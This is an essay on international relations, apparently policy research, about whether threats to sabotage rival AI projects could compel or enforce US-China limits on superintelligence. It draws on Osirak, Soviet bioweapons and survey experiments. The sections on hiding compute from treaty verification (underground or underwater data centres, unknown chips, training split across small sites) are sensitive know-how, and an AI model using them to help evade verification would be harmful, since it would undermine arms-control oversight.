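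An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, lists this problem among the limits of cyber coercion, along with the difficulty of producing a particular effect at the right moment. *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) concludes that cyber power has limited value for coercion by itself but can help when combined with other tools. Brendan Green and Austin Long have studied the wider choice between revealing a secret military capability for political effect and concealing it for use in war.

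A state might get round the problem if it had enough of these capabilities to give one away. Writers in War on the Rocks have explored coercion with zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. A threat can also work without proof if the target can't rule it out. Delaney suggests that China could merely claim to have planted hidden flaws in American AI systems, which might stop the United States from trusting them with sensitive military work. That would make the systems less useful, but the United States would not learn from the claim what China wanted.

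Missiles are easier to demonstrate than cyberweapons, because seeing a missile test doesn't let a rival block the missile with a software update. The threats that are easiest to prove are therefore also the most likely to start a war.

### The assurance dilemma

The example has so far assumed that a target is safe once it accepts the deal. Suppose instead that the target expects to be attacked with probability q even if it complies, and that an attack would wipe out everything it gained from the deal. The deal is then worth 40 × (1 − q). At q = 50 percent it is worth 20, the same as racing under threat, and at any higher q the target does better by racing. Schelling made the same point in *Arms and Influence* when he wrote that "One more step and I shoot" only works as a threat if it also means "And if you stop I won't."

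A stronger sabotage threat lowers the value of racing, so the target can tolerate more distrust before it rejects the deal.

| Chance that sabotage would destroy the project | Value of racing | The deal wins if the chance of attack after complying is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 35 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 20 | 50% |
| 80% | 5 | 87.5% |

But a stronger threat may also raise q, by the logic of Pauly's assurance dilemma. Moving down one row in the table makes the deal less attractive relative to racing only if q also rises by more than 37.5 percentage points. That is a large increase, so the arithmetic does not show that stronger threats usually backfire.

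Evidence from real disputes gives more reason for concern. Pauly studied four attempts to stop nuclear programmes, in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. *When Do Threats Work?* reports that targets gave way most directly after they came to trust that complying would spare them the threatened punishment, rather than after they came to believe the threat. Four cases can't settle the matter, and Pauly also found that Iran made a partial concession without any attempt to reassure it, when it curtailed its weapons work in 2003 under severe threats.

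*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* tested the trade-off in a 2018 survey of 1,028 Americans. They read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. The researchers varied whether China had the stronger forces in the region, and whether it had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam or made further demands. When China was stronger, respondents found its threats more believable and its promises less so. They found its promises more believable when it had kept the earlier bargain. The researchers do not claim to know which effect of power is larger. Survey respondents also have much less at stake than a government under threat.

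Beijing and Washington have no public record of making and keeping bargains over AI sabotage, and some of their older history is discouraging. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, who ran the survey, cite the political scientist Thomas Christensen's account of the Korean War. When American troops crossed into North Korea in October 1950, Mao concluded that the United States intended aggression and dismissed its later promises of restraint.

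Pauly gives several reasons why a target might expect punishment whatever it does. A threatener often makes several demands at once. South Africa's leaders thought conceding on nuclear weapons would bring no relief from sanctions, because the sanctions were also about apartheid. China could likewise fear that a concession on AI would change little while its dispute with Washington over Taiwan continued. A target may also face several threateners. Russia, for example, might still threaten an American project that China had agreed to leave alone. A concession can also reveal secrets, such as a data centre the rival had not known about.

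Those making a threat can reduce these fears by separating their demands, so that partial compliance earns partial relief, and by showing that they control anyone who might spoil the deal. They can also tell the target how much they already know about it. The United States and Britain shared intelligence with Libya before the 2003 agreement on its nuclear programme, to show Muammar Qaddafi that owning up would reveal little new. Washington could similarly show Beijing a list of the Chinese AI sites it had found, though the list would also tell Beijing which sites it had missed.

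AI might allow new kinds of assurance. Delaney suggests that the United States could make it a rule that its AI systems must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build systems without this safeguard. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint, and China would need some way to check that it had.

Assurances may matter less in some disputes than Pauly's cases imply. In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, a formal model by Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus, threats are widely useful because they help a state get a better share of any peaceful settlement, while assurances are necessary only when war would break out without them. The table is consistent with this, since a target that already thinks an attack after compliance is unlikely needs little further reassurance. But when two governments each suspect the other of seeking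 domination, q, the perceived chance of such an attack, is unlikely to be low.

### Compelling a deal and enforcing one

A threat can also deter a rival from breaking an agreement it has already accepted, which should be easier than compelling it to accept one. The "Protective Actions" article in MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty shows what such a threat might look like.

Under the article, a state may sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware only if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it must stop once the other parties confirm that the danger has passed. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Parties promise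 not to retaliate against an attack that meets these terms, and the treaty's Executive Council reviews each one.

These rules address much of the assurance dilemma, because the target knows in advance how to end an attack and what the attacker may not demand next. The draft also sets lines that inspectors can check, banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and keeping any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s inside monitored sites. Abecassis helped write the draft and has also criticised MAIM. The two positions are consistent, because most of the objections about vague lines and poor visibility weaken once states have agreed on the lines and admitted inspectors.

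The draft treaty still has gaps. The Executive Council must agree by consensus before inspectors can enter a suspected site at short notice, and its founding members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Each would also run its own verification, but would again rely partly on spies to do it. The article on "Protective Actions" also applies to states that never signed or have withdrawn. For a country that never agreed to the rules, these actions are simply a threat, with all the difficulties of compellence.

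Threats may be needed to enforce a treaty even if they would not persuade a rival to sign one. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that both uses require the same equipment, but a government that has agreed to enforcement has a reason to tolerate it, which a government facing an ultimatum lacks.

### Would fear of losing control be enough?

If governments came to fear superintelligence itself, they might stop without any threats. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this possibility with two states that each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. Whether the states race or pause depends mainly on how bad each government thinks the catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely.

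Two evenly matched states might expect the winner to gain everything and have a fairly firm idea of what winning requires. In the model, both then race if they think the harm from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each does what it expects the other to do. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Fear of catastrophe alone can therefore stop a race, but it has to be very strong if the states don't trust each other.

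Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing. They cite opinion polls, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which attracted more than 30,000 signatures, and the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed that year. This evidence shows that many people are worried, but not how American or Chinese leaders would weigh a catastrophe against losing to the other country. Roussel and colleagues themselves judge that the room for a moratorium currently seems limited.

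Another model, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), helps explain why fear may not be enough. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits is safe as long as both sides can retaliate, but a state that holds back from an AI race is dominated if its rival succeeds, and both are ruined if the rival loses control of its AI.

Sabotage is different because it hurts only the state that races. Suppose, in Roussel and colleagues' model, that the leading state has a 73 percent chance of winning if both pause, and that both states think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good. The leader would keep to a mutual pause, but the laggard would break it, and the leader would then race too. The model doesn't include sabotage, but it is easy to add. If breaking the pause gave the laggard about a 22 percent chance of losing its project to sabotage and getting nothing,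 it would do better to keep to the pause. A fairly weak threat of sabotage could therefore sustain a pause that would fail if the states feared only a catastrophe.

That threat protects a pause that both states have already accepted, but a threat made earlier could make a pause harder to achieve. Roussel and colleagues include hostility between the states in the "winner's advantage", since losing to an enemy is worse than losing to a moderate rival. If a threat increased hostility enough to raise that advantage from 0.7 to its maximum of 1, evenly matched states would have to fear a catastrophe about twice as much before a mutual pause could hold.

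## Do threats push programmes into hiding?

A government threatened with sabotage can negotiate a deal, race openly, or hide its AI work. A hidden project is harder to sabotage but also harder to inspect. A threat meant to lead to verified limits could therefore make verification impossible.

### Comply, harden or hide

A government under threat can comply, as Libya did when it gave up its nuclear programme in 2003. It can instead harden its project with air defences, tighter computer security and duplicate sites, or conceal it. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller notes that governments mostly pay for such defences in advance and often lose efficiency too.

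Hardening a project does much less damage to a later agreement than hiding it. A data centre under ten metres of concrete is still at a known location, and its owners can invite inspectors in to count the chips. If a government has hidden part of its project, inspectors may doubt that they have seen everything even after it opens every declared site.

Being able to hide a project can also make a deal less attractive. In the earlier example, racing in the open under threat was worth 20 and a fully trusted deal was worth 40. Suppose a hidden project would be smaller, worth 40 instead of 50 if it succeeded, but sabotage would have only a 20 percent chance of destroying it. After subtracting 5 spent on secrecy, its expected value would be 27. The government would then prefer the hidden race if it saw more than about a one-in-three chance that its rival would attack after a deal. If it could not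 hide the project, it would accept a risk of up to one in two.

### Iraq after Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, usually called Osirak. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so it had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Israel did not trust these safeguards. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) reports that Israeli agents damaged the reactor's core with explosives at a French plant in April 1979, and may have murdered three engineers who worked for the programme. On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started up, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in a raid that took less than two minutes.

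Osirak would have been a poor source of material for a bomb. Estimates of how much plutonium it could make in a year ranged from 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 8 kilograms (Israel). Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. French technicians were always on site. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times without anyone noticing.

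Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and concluded that the Osirak raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Braut-Hegghammer calls its effects mixed because the raid also pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. But Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later.

Three months after the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had been in prison since 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT. Inspectors could then keep confirming that Osirak was a ruin while Iraq worked on a bomb elsewhere. Reiter reports that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their factories and to hide the heat they gave off.

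The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, by Reiter's figures. Other accounts support the later numbers. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* cites David Kay's October 1991 testimony to the US Senate. Kay, who had led inspections in Iraq, estimated that the nuclear side had employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Early estimates put the cost at $5 billion, and later ones at $10 billion. But the growth took a decade, and the figures don't show how much of it Iraq would have paid for anyway.

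By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and secret plans for 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough material for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994, but the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work.

### Had Saddam wanted a bomb all along?

People who defend the raid argue that Iraq was already seeking a bomb, and records captured after the 2003 invasion support them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011) quotes Saddam telling officers in 1978 that an Arab bomb would cancel out Israel's nuclear threats, so that Arab armies could fight a long conventional war to win back the land lost in 1967. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) likewise finds that his nuclear aims were offensive as well as defensive, which makes Iraq the greedy kind of state that the deterrence model describes.

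The records show what Saddam wanted more clearly than what Iraq was doing. In March 1979 Saddam talked of pressing the Soviet Union for a single weapon. Reiter also reports that Saddam ordered Iraqi scientists that December to build one, but this claim comes from a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whom colleagues and a former inspector have accused of exaggerating. Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, describes Osirak as a way to gain know-how in case Iraq later acquired a better reactor that nobody inspected. Saddam's ambition therefore probably predated the raid, which gave him a reason to spend far more on it and to stop relying on facilities that foreigners could see. The CIA's 1983 assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program*, likewise called the raid a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions.

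Another defence, by Jeremy Tamsett, is that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991 because the raid had forced it to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium. Reiter replies that inspectors would have caught Iraq diverting plutonium and that France would then have cut off the fuel. Iraq also had other problems to solve before it could build a working bomb. If Reiter is right, however, Iraq might eventually have started a secret programme even without the raid, to get round the inspectors. Reiter accepts this but thinks the raid made it happen sooner.

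For verified limits, the secrecy matters more than the dispute over timing, and it is better documented. Before 1981, foreign technicians and inspectors could monitor Iraq's most important nuclear site, but afterwards the site they were monitoring was in ruins.

### Syria and the Soviet Union

Syria reacted differently after Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert, in September 2007. The IAEA later judged that the building was very likely an undeclared reactor, which Syria denied. Syria cleared the site, put up a different building there and did not rebuild the reactor.

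One possible explanation, from Braut-Hegghammer's brief, is that a state in the early stages of nuclear research may find it too expensive to start again after an attack, and may struggle to find another foreign supplier. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and some of its officials will have an interest in doing so. Syria fits the first description because it had relied on North Korean help, but civil war broke out there in 2011, so nobody can say whether it would have tried again. Iraq fits less well. It was also at an early stage in 1981, yet it greatly expanded its efforts, perhaps because it had oil money and a ruler set on confronting Israel.

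Syria had also hidden its reactor before anyone bombed it. It may have learned to do so from the 1981 attack on Osirak, since Reiter notes that several other states began to disperse and conceal their nuclear sites afterwards. If so, a single attack can encourage secrecy in countries other than its target.

The Soviet Union shows that a state may hide a weapons programme without any threat of sabotage. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, three years after the United States renounced such weapons. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections. Soviet leaders soon set up Biopreparat, supposedly to make medicines, and used it to conceal a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted to the programme only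 in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of its senior managers, recalled that Soviet officials had never believed the American renunciation.

Critics of sabotage threats therefore can't assume that AI work would stay in the open without such threats. The Soviet Union could cheat because germ research for weapons looks much like germ research for vaccines, and because nobody had the right to check. Much AI work is also easy to pass off as something else. The United States and China are closer to Braut-Hegghammer's advanced states than to Syria in their ability to recover from an attack. Bombing a data centre would not destroy the expertise of the people who used it, or copies of their software stored elsewhere. Chips would be harder to replace, especially for China, which has fewer advanced ones.

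### Inspections that help an attacker

A state may refuse inspections even when it isn't cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side would gain by attacking. At some military bases no inspection can meet both conditions, because anyone who looks closely enough to rule out forbidden weapons will also learn how best to bomb the base.

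If spying is good enough, rivals can make a deal without inspections. Between the world wars, for example, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could monitor, but did not limit armies or air forces. If rivals need inspections, a deal depends on how much else the inspectors would learn. In Coe and Vaynman's model, fear of cheating prevents a deal only when inspections would reveal something of military use. Otherwise, rivals could always make a deal, however tempted they were to cheat, by letting each other see everything.

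Suppose a state has AI assets worth 40 and sees a 25 percent chance that its rival will attack them despite a deal. Without inspections, the rival knows little about where the assets are, and a strike would have a 30 percent chance of succeeding. The state's expected loss is 40 × 0.25 × 0.3, or 3. If the state admits inspectors and what they learn raises the strike's chance of success to 80 percent, the expected loss rises to 8, even if the state is keeping every promise.

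The expected loss that inspections add rises with the threat. If the state thinks an attack is twice as likely, inspections raise its expected loss by 10, from 6 to 16. If the deal is worth 40, as before, the risk of attack reduces that to 24 once inspectors arrive. The state would do better with the hidden race, which was worth 27.

Hendrycks and Khoja would object that inspections should make an attack less likely. In the example, inspections are worthwhile if they cut the chance of attack from 25 percent to below about 9 percent. They might do that if the rival fears only a secret rush to build superintelligence, but this is much less likely if the rival has other reasons to want the target weak.

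After the Gulf War, the United States did have other reasons to want Iraq weak, since it was trying to bring down Saddam's government. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to organise Saddam's overthrow. But Iraq had also ruined its credibility by hiding most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected, so American officials had good reason to think it was still hiding something. In 2002 they concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons, and the invasion followed a year later.

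### How much would AI inspections give away?

In the same collection as Mueller, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses of AI look alike and share the same systems, so a foreign inspector would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using them. That would expose both military weaknesses and commercial secrets. Inspecting a nuclear power station is safer because it reveals little about a country's wider military. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI itself will fail. Instead, they want the leading states and companies to agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on separate hardware.

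Their argument is strong against limits on what AI may do but weaker against limits on hardware, because inspectors can count chips without reading the software. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys ways to enforce AI agreements, including tamper-proof cameras, meters on a data centre's power and network, and cryptographic proofs of which training run took place. The proofs could protect trade secrets. It is still uncertain whether such methods would work for every kind of chip, but Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could always fall back on switching off a monitored site.

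None of these tools would hide a data centre's location, but that hardly matters for the biggest sites, because satellites have already found them. If a strike on a visible site already had a 70 percent chance of succeeding, inspections that raised it to 80 percent would increase the expected loss in the example only from 7 to 8. Inspections become dangerous to a state mainly once it has begun to hide things. A threat that leads owners to hide their data centres therefore also gives them a stronger reason to keep inspectors out.

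### What can an AI project hide?

Making advanced chips in secret is very hard. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines that print their finest features. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no secret factory could currently produce frontier AI chips.

Hendrycks and Khoja are broadly right that the biggest data centres are also hard to hide. One with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw as much power as a large town (about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025). Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, largely by their cooling equipment. But a state could generate the power secretly, since some naval reactors can produce more than 100 megawatts. It could also build underground, where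 a satellite image may not distinguish a data centre from other tunnelling.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider a state more likely to hide a data centre underground or in a disguised factory than underwater. A Chinese company already runs small commercial data centres on the seabed off Hainan. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a frontier system underwater on 100,000 H100-class chips, and found that it could manage the power and cooling but not the repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, and technicians usually fix such faults by hand. Only 20 or 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and other countries can track those ships. Once the site was running, though, other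 countries probably wouldn't notice its heat unless it was in shallow, calm water.

Satellites may miss a data centre that uses less than 10 megawatts, which is enough to power about 10,000 H100s. The MIRI draft treaty sets its limit about 600 times lower, at 16 H100s. To find sites this small, inspectors would have to rely on sales records, spies and whistleblowers, and smaller sites leave less of this evidence. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands or even millions of the rest have no known owner. Most of these chips probably belong to small, law-abiding firms, but there are enough to equip several large secret projects.

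A government could also split a large training run among a dozen or so small sites. Researchers have already trained modest language models on computers in different countries that exchange updates only occasionally. It is much less clear whether a state could secretly train a frontier system this way. Each site would be easy to miss, but more sites would mean more staff who might talk and more network traffic for spies to notice.

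In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Arnold argues that work inside a known data centre can be harder to detect than the data centre itself, and that chips and buildings are unreliable signs of progress because a better algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had needed relatively little hardware. Washington might also make the opposite mistake, sabotaging a Chinese chip stockpile meant for an ordinary cloud computing service because it looked like a rush to build superintelligence.

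| Activity | How hard to hide | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making advanced chips | Very hard | A handful of firms control the supply |
| Running 100,000 H100-class chips on one site | Hard | Construction, power and cooling are visible |
| Splitting a large training run among small sites | Uncertain | Each site is inconspicuous, but staff and network traffic could give them away |
| Running a few thousand chips | Fairly easy | The building looks ordinary |
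| Automating AI research in a known data centre | Easy | The chips and buildings look the same from outside |
| Developing algorithms or copying finished systems | Very easy | Neither needs a distinctive building |

Fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter, is among the easier activities to hide. A rival would probably need informants or hackers inside the laboratory to detect it, and a laboratory that expected sabotage would work harder to keep them out. AI companies now reveal much voluntarily. Vaynman and Volpe expect major breakthroughs to remain fairly public because companies profit from announcing them. Many Chinese developers also release their models for anyone to study. Governments that feared sabotage might stop both the announcements and the releases. Arnold expects them to rely on extreme secrecy, and perhaps to spread false information that makes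 their progress look slower.

The effect on an agreement would depend largely on when governments began hiding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if inspectors could track every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Inspectors could miss chips that a government had hidden during years of sabotage threats, and tracking new chips would never reveal them.

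## Do people who are threatened back down or dig in?

The public may also punish a leader who gives in to a foreign threat. In the earlier example, a fully trusted deal was worth 20 more to the target than racing openly under threat. If the leader counted the punishment as a loss of more than 20, racing would again look better than the deal.

Research on American opinion has long suggested that support for a war tends to fall as casualties mount, and that the first few deaths reduce it most. But the attack on Pearl Harbor led Americans to support a war they had opposed. *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) calls this reaction provocation. Its existence is hard to prove from historical cases, because attacks usually happen in disputes that are already getting worse, and because an attack may reveal something new about the attacker. The paper uses a survey experiment to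 rule out these explanations.

### A death over the East China Sea

In a February 2016 experiment, 1,761 Americans recruited through a website for small paid tasks read about a dispute with China over American military flights in the East China Sea. Each person read one of five versions, assigned at random, and then said how far the United States should go to assert its claims.

| What respondents read | Share who would use force if necessary |
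| --- | --- |
| No incident | 40% |
| An American pilot dies when his plane crashes in a storm | 43% |
| A Chinese plane makes dangerous passes and nearly hits an American one | 46% |
| The same passes end in a collision that kills the American pilot | 58% |
| China shoots down an American plane and the pilot dies | 64% |

The near miss and the collision involved the same Chinese behaviour, and only luck separated their outcomes. People who read the two versions had similar views of China's plans and military strength, but support for force was 12 points higher among those who read about the collision, in which the pilot died. The storm had no clear effect, so respondents were not reacting to just any loss.

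The shooting also made people more willing to risk a war. The share who would accept at least a low risk of war rose from 42 percent with no incident to 58 percent with the shooting, though most of them would accept only a low risk. Half the respondents read that China had the stronger forces in the region and half read that the United States did, but this barely changed their answers. Superior strength may therefore do little to make a public concede.

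The near miss is the closest of the five versions to a threat of sabotage, and its effect was small. Dafoe and colleagues did not test the difference between 40 and 46 percent, and with about 350 people in each group, chance could easily explain it. The experiment is good evidence that killing someone provokes the public, but weak evidence that threatening harm does. China did not say in any version what it would do if the flights continued. The respondents were also judging an imaginary crisis, so a tough answer had no consequences for them.

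Threats have sometimes provoked people even when no one was hurt. In the XYZ Affair of the 1790s, French agents demanded bribes from American diplomats. Americans were furious and rallied to the slogan "Millions for defense but not one cent for tribute".

### Anger, reputation and reactance

People who dig in may be angry and want to hurt whoever hurt them. They may instead be protecting a reputation, because a country that backs down once could invite further challenges. Or they may feel what psychologists call reactance, the urge to defend a choice that someone is trying to take away. For instance, an American official who was already thinking of pausing a training run might lose interest once Beijing demanded it.

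Dafoe and colleagues tested for these motives by asking people to rate the importance of various considerations from 0 to 3. The shooting raised the rating for "punishing China" by 0.41 points compared with no incident, and the collision raised it by 0.23 compared with the near miss. The rating for America's reputation barely changed after the shooting and rose by only 0.14 after the collision, which could be chance. They conclude that revenge and honour mattered more than calculations about future challenges. That seems right for this scenario, although people often don't know why they feel as they do.

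Reactance is the motive most relevant to threats, because a demand can trigger it without any injury. In *The Psychology of Coercion Failure* (2023), Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman argue that it helps explain why targets resist threats in international politics. Most of the older evidence comes from other fields. In *Words that trigger*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants, because earlier research had disagreed about how reactance affects persuasion. People's reactions to health messages are a poor guide to how a government that fears losing its data centres would react to a threat.

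An experiment could separate the motives by changing one feature of a threat at a time. Suppose one group reads that a heatwave will probably cut the power to an American data centre unless its owners stop a training run, and another reads that China will cut the power unless they stop. The expected loss is the same, so any extra defiance in the second group must come from a foreign government making a demand. If the demand is secret, no other country will see the United States give in, and concern for reputation should mostly disappear. Letting the owners choose how to comply should reduce reactance but have little effect on anger, while an apology for past sabotage should reduce anger more. Dafoe and colleagues could rule out some rival explanations, but they couldn't isolate reactance because no version of their experiment included a demand.

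### Giving way in front of an audience

A threat can make a concession unpopular even if it doesn't make people want to fight. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2017) tested this with a 2015 survey in China about an imaginary crisis with Japan. The survey measured approval of a leader who made concessions, giving one group of respondents no reason for the concessions and others various reasons. Approval was higher than in the group given no reason if the leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's peaceful identity, accepted United Nations mediation or cited the harm conflict would do to China's development. It was lower if the leader backed down in response to American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks.

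Respondents therefore accepted the harm from a conflict as a reason to concede, but not when the United States threatened them with it. Reactance would explain this, but so would wounded pride. A Chinese leader might still concede and accept the lower approval, since a war could be far worse. The United States was also an outsider in this crisis, whereas it would be China's main rival in a dispute over AI.

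However, another of Quek's experiments, *Untying Hands* (2022), found that a counterthreat could reduce the political damage to a leader who backs down after publicly committing to stand firm, according to an abstract on the University of Hong Kong's page *Professor Kai QUEK*. Reassurance or an appeal to shared norms could also reduce it. Perhaps such a leader needs an excuse to back down, and a counterthreat provides one. If so, a Chinese threat might do less political damage to an American president who had already vowed to win the AI race than to one who had made no such promise.

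What each side says about a deal afterwards can also matter. In an experiment during the US-China trade war, Quek and John Koo found ways for the Chinese government to reduce public disapproval of a retreat by presenting it as a victory. But the benefit could disappear if the United States also claimed victory, even when the United States was the one retreating. An American president who boasted that threats had forced Beijing to negotiate over AI could therefore make it harder for Beijing to sign an agreement.

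### Does it help to see the rival's point of view?

Getting each side to imagine the other's position may not prevent spirals, even if they begin because governments don't realise how threatening they look. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek tested the effect of perspective-taking with matching surveys of the Chinese and American publics, published in 2024. According to the University of Hong Kong abstract, people in both countries reasoned much as the security dilemma predicts. Taking the other side's perspective helped less than scholars had assumed, and it could backfire when people felt that their identity or goals were under threat. An American who tries to see AI as Beijing does may end up more convinced that Beijing wants to win. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026) also warns American officials about the risks of perspective-taking with China.

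In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) tried other remedies on both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about economic ties, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, or the fact that each side frightens the other. None of these easily reduced the sense of threat. Montgomery's first condition for safe reassurance is that defensive weapons can be distinguished from offensive ones, but even where this holds, it may do little for public opinion. However, a few sentences in a survey are much weaker than years of inspections, so the result is better evidence against speeches than against arms control.

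### Private threats and secret sabotage

Dafoe and colleagues reviewed past crises and judge that an incident is more provocative when it is deadly, public, explicit, deliberate or insulting, and when nobody apologises. Covert AI sabotage would usually be deliberate, but it might kill no one and stay secret, so it should anger the public much less than a shot-down plane. A missile strike on a data centre would probably kill people and be impossible to hide, so the experiment is a much better guide to attacks of that kind.

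Many acts of sabotage would be neither fully secret nor openly admitted. *Denying the Obvious*, a 2024 study, examines why actions that a government denies tend not to escalate, even when its role is obvious. It uses three experiments, the first with 954 people, and considers insult and reputation as possible reasons. A denial may help because the attacker isn't publicly daring the target to respond.

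But a government can't apologise for something it denies doing, and public apologies have calmed several disputes, including the one that followed the 2001 collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter near Hainan. Uncertainty about the facts does not guarantee calm either. When the USS *Maine* sank in 1898, Americans were outraged even though nobody knew whether the cause was an accident or a Spanish attack. An unexplained failure at an American data centre during a crisis over Taiwan might cause similar outrage. The president might be unable to keep the failure quiet, because the site would probably belong to a private company whose customers would notice if it stopped working.

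Private threats make it easier for the target to concede. If Beijing warned Washington through a back channel, the president could slow a project and call it a safety decision, and voters would not know of a foreign threat to resent. Officials would still know about it, so they could still feel anger and reactance. Secrecy also makes bluffing less risky. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) found in two survey experiments in China that citizens disapproved more strongly when their government threatened force and then failed to act. A public threat is therefore more believable, but it makes retreat harder for both governments.

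The same problem affects promises. Quek's experiments also show that leaders can lose support if they promise not to fight and then enter a conflict. This might give some credibility to a public pledge never to sabotage foreign AI projects, like the one Mazarr recommends. But the public can punish a leader only for sabotage it hears about, and Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would care much about a broken promise to an adversary.

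### How far does public opinion bind leaders?

Leaders who face elections can still resist pressure to retaliate, at least when the alternative is nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Soviet forces shot down an American plane and killed its pilot, the kind of incident that provoked respondents most in the East China Sea experiment. President Kennedy's military commanders pressed for a strike, but he offered Nikita Khrushchev a deal, which Khrushchev accepted.

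Chinese leaders don't face competitive national elections and have more control over what the public hears. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* observes that Beijing nevertheless often says popular nationalism limits its room to compromise. That may be partly true, but the claim is also useful in negotiations with foreign governments. The Chinese government can also calm the public. Quek and Samuel Chan found that its usual methods of persuasion made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, even when their feelings about the rival didn't change. The methods worked less well on the most patriotic citizens. *Harnessing the Masses*, a 2021 dissertation, argues that support for hawkish policies can also fade, giving Chinese leaders a reason to back down.

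Chinese leaders can also limit their own options by what they say in public. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses two survey experiments and one natural experiment to show that leaders who denounce a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. A government that said nothing about a sabotaged training run would avoid this added disapproval. Public opinion would therefore probably constrain Beijing less than Washington over covert sabotage, unless Beijing chose to publicise the attack.

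Most of these experiments tested ordinary citizens, but if the sabotage stayed secret, the reactions of a few officials would matter far more than the public's. In a large experiment described on Kertzer's research page, *Joshua D. Kertzer*, groups began with a higher estimate of an opponent's resolve than individuals did and changed their minds less when new information arrived. A group of advisers might therefore take an early threat seriously but be slow to notice that the rival had softened.

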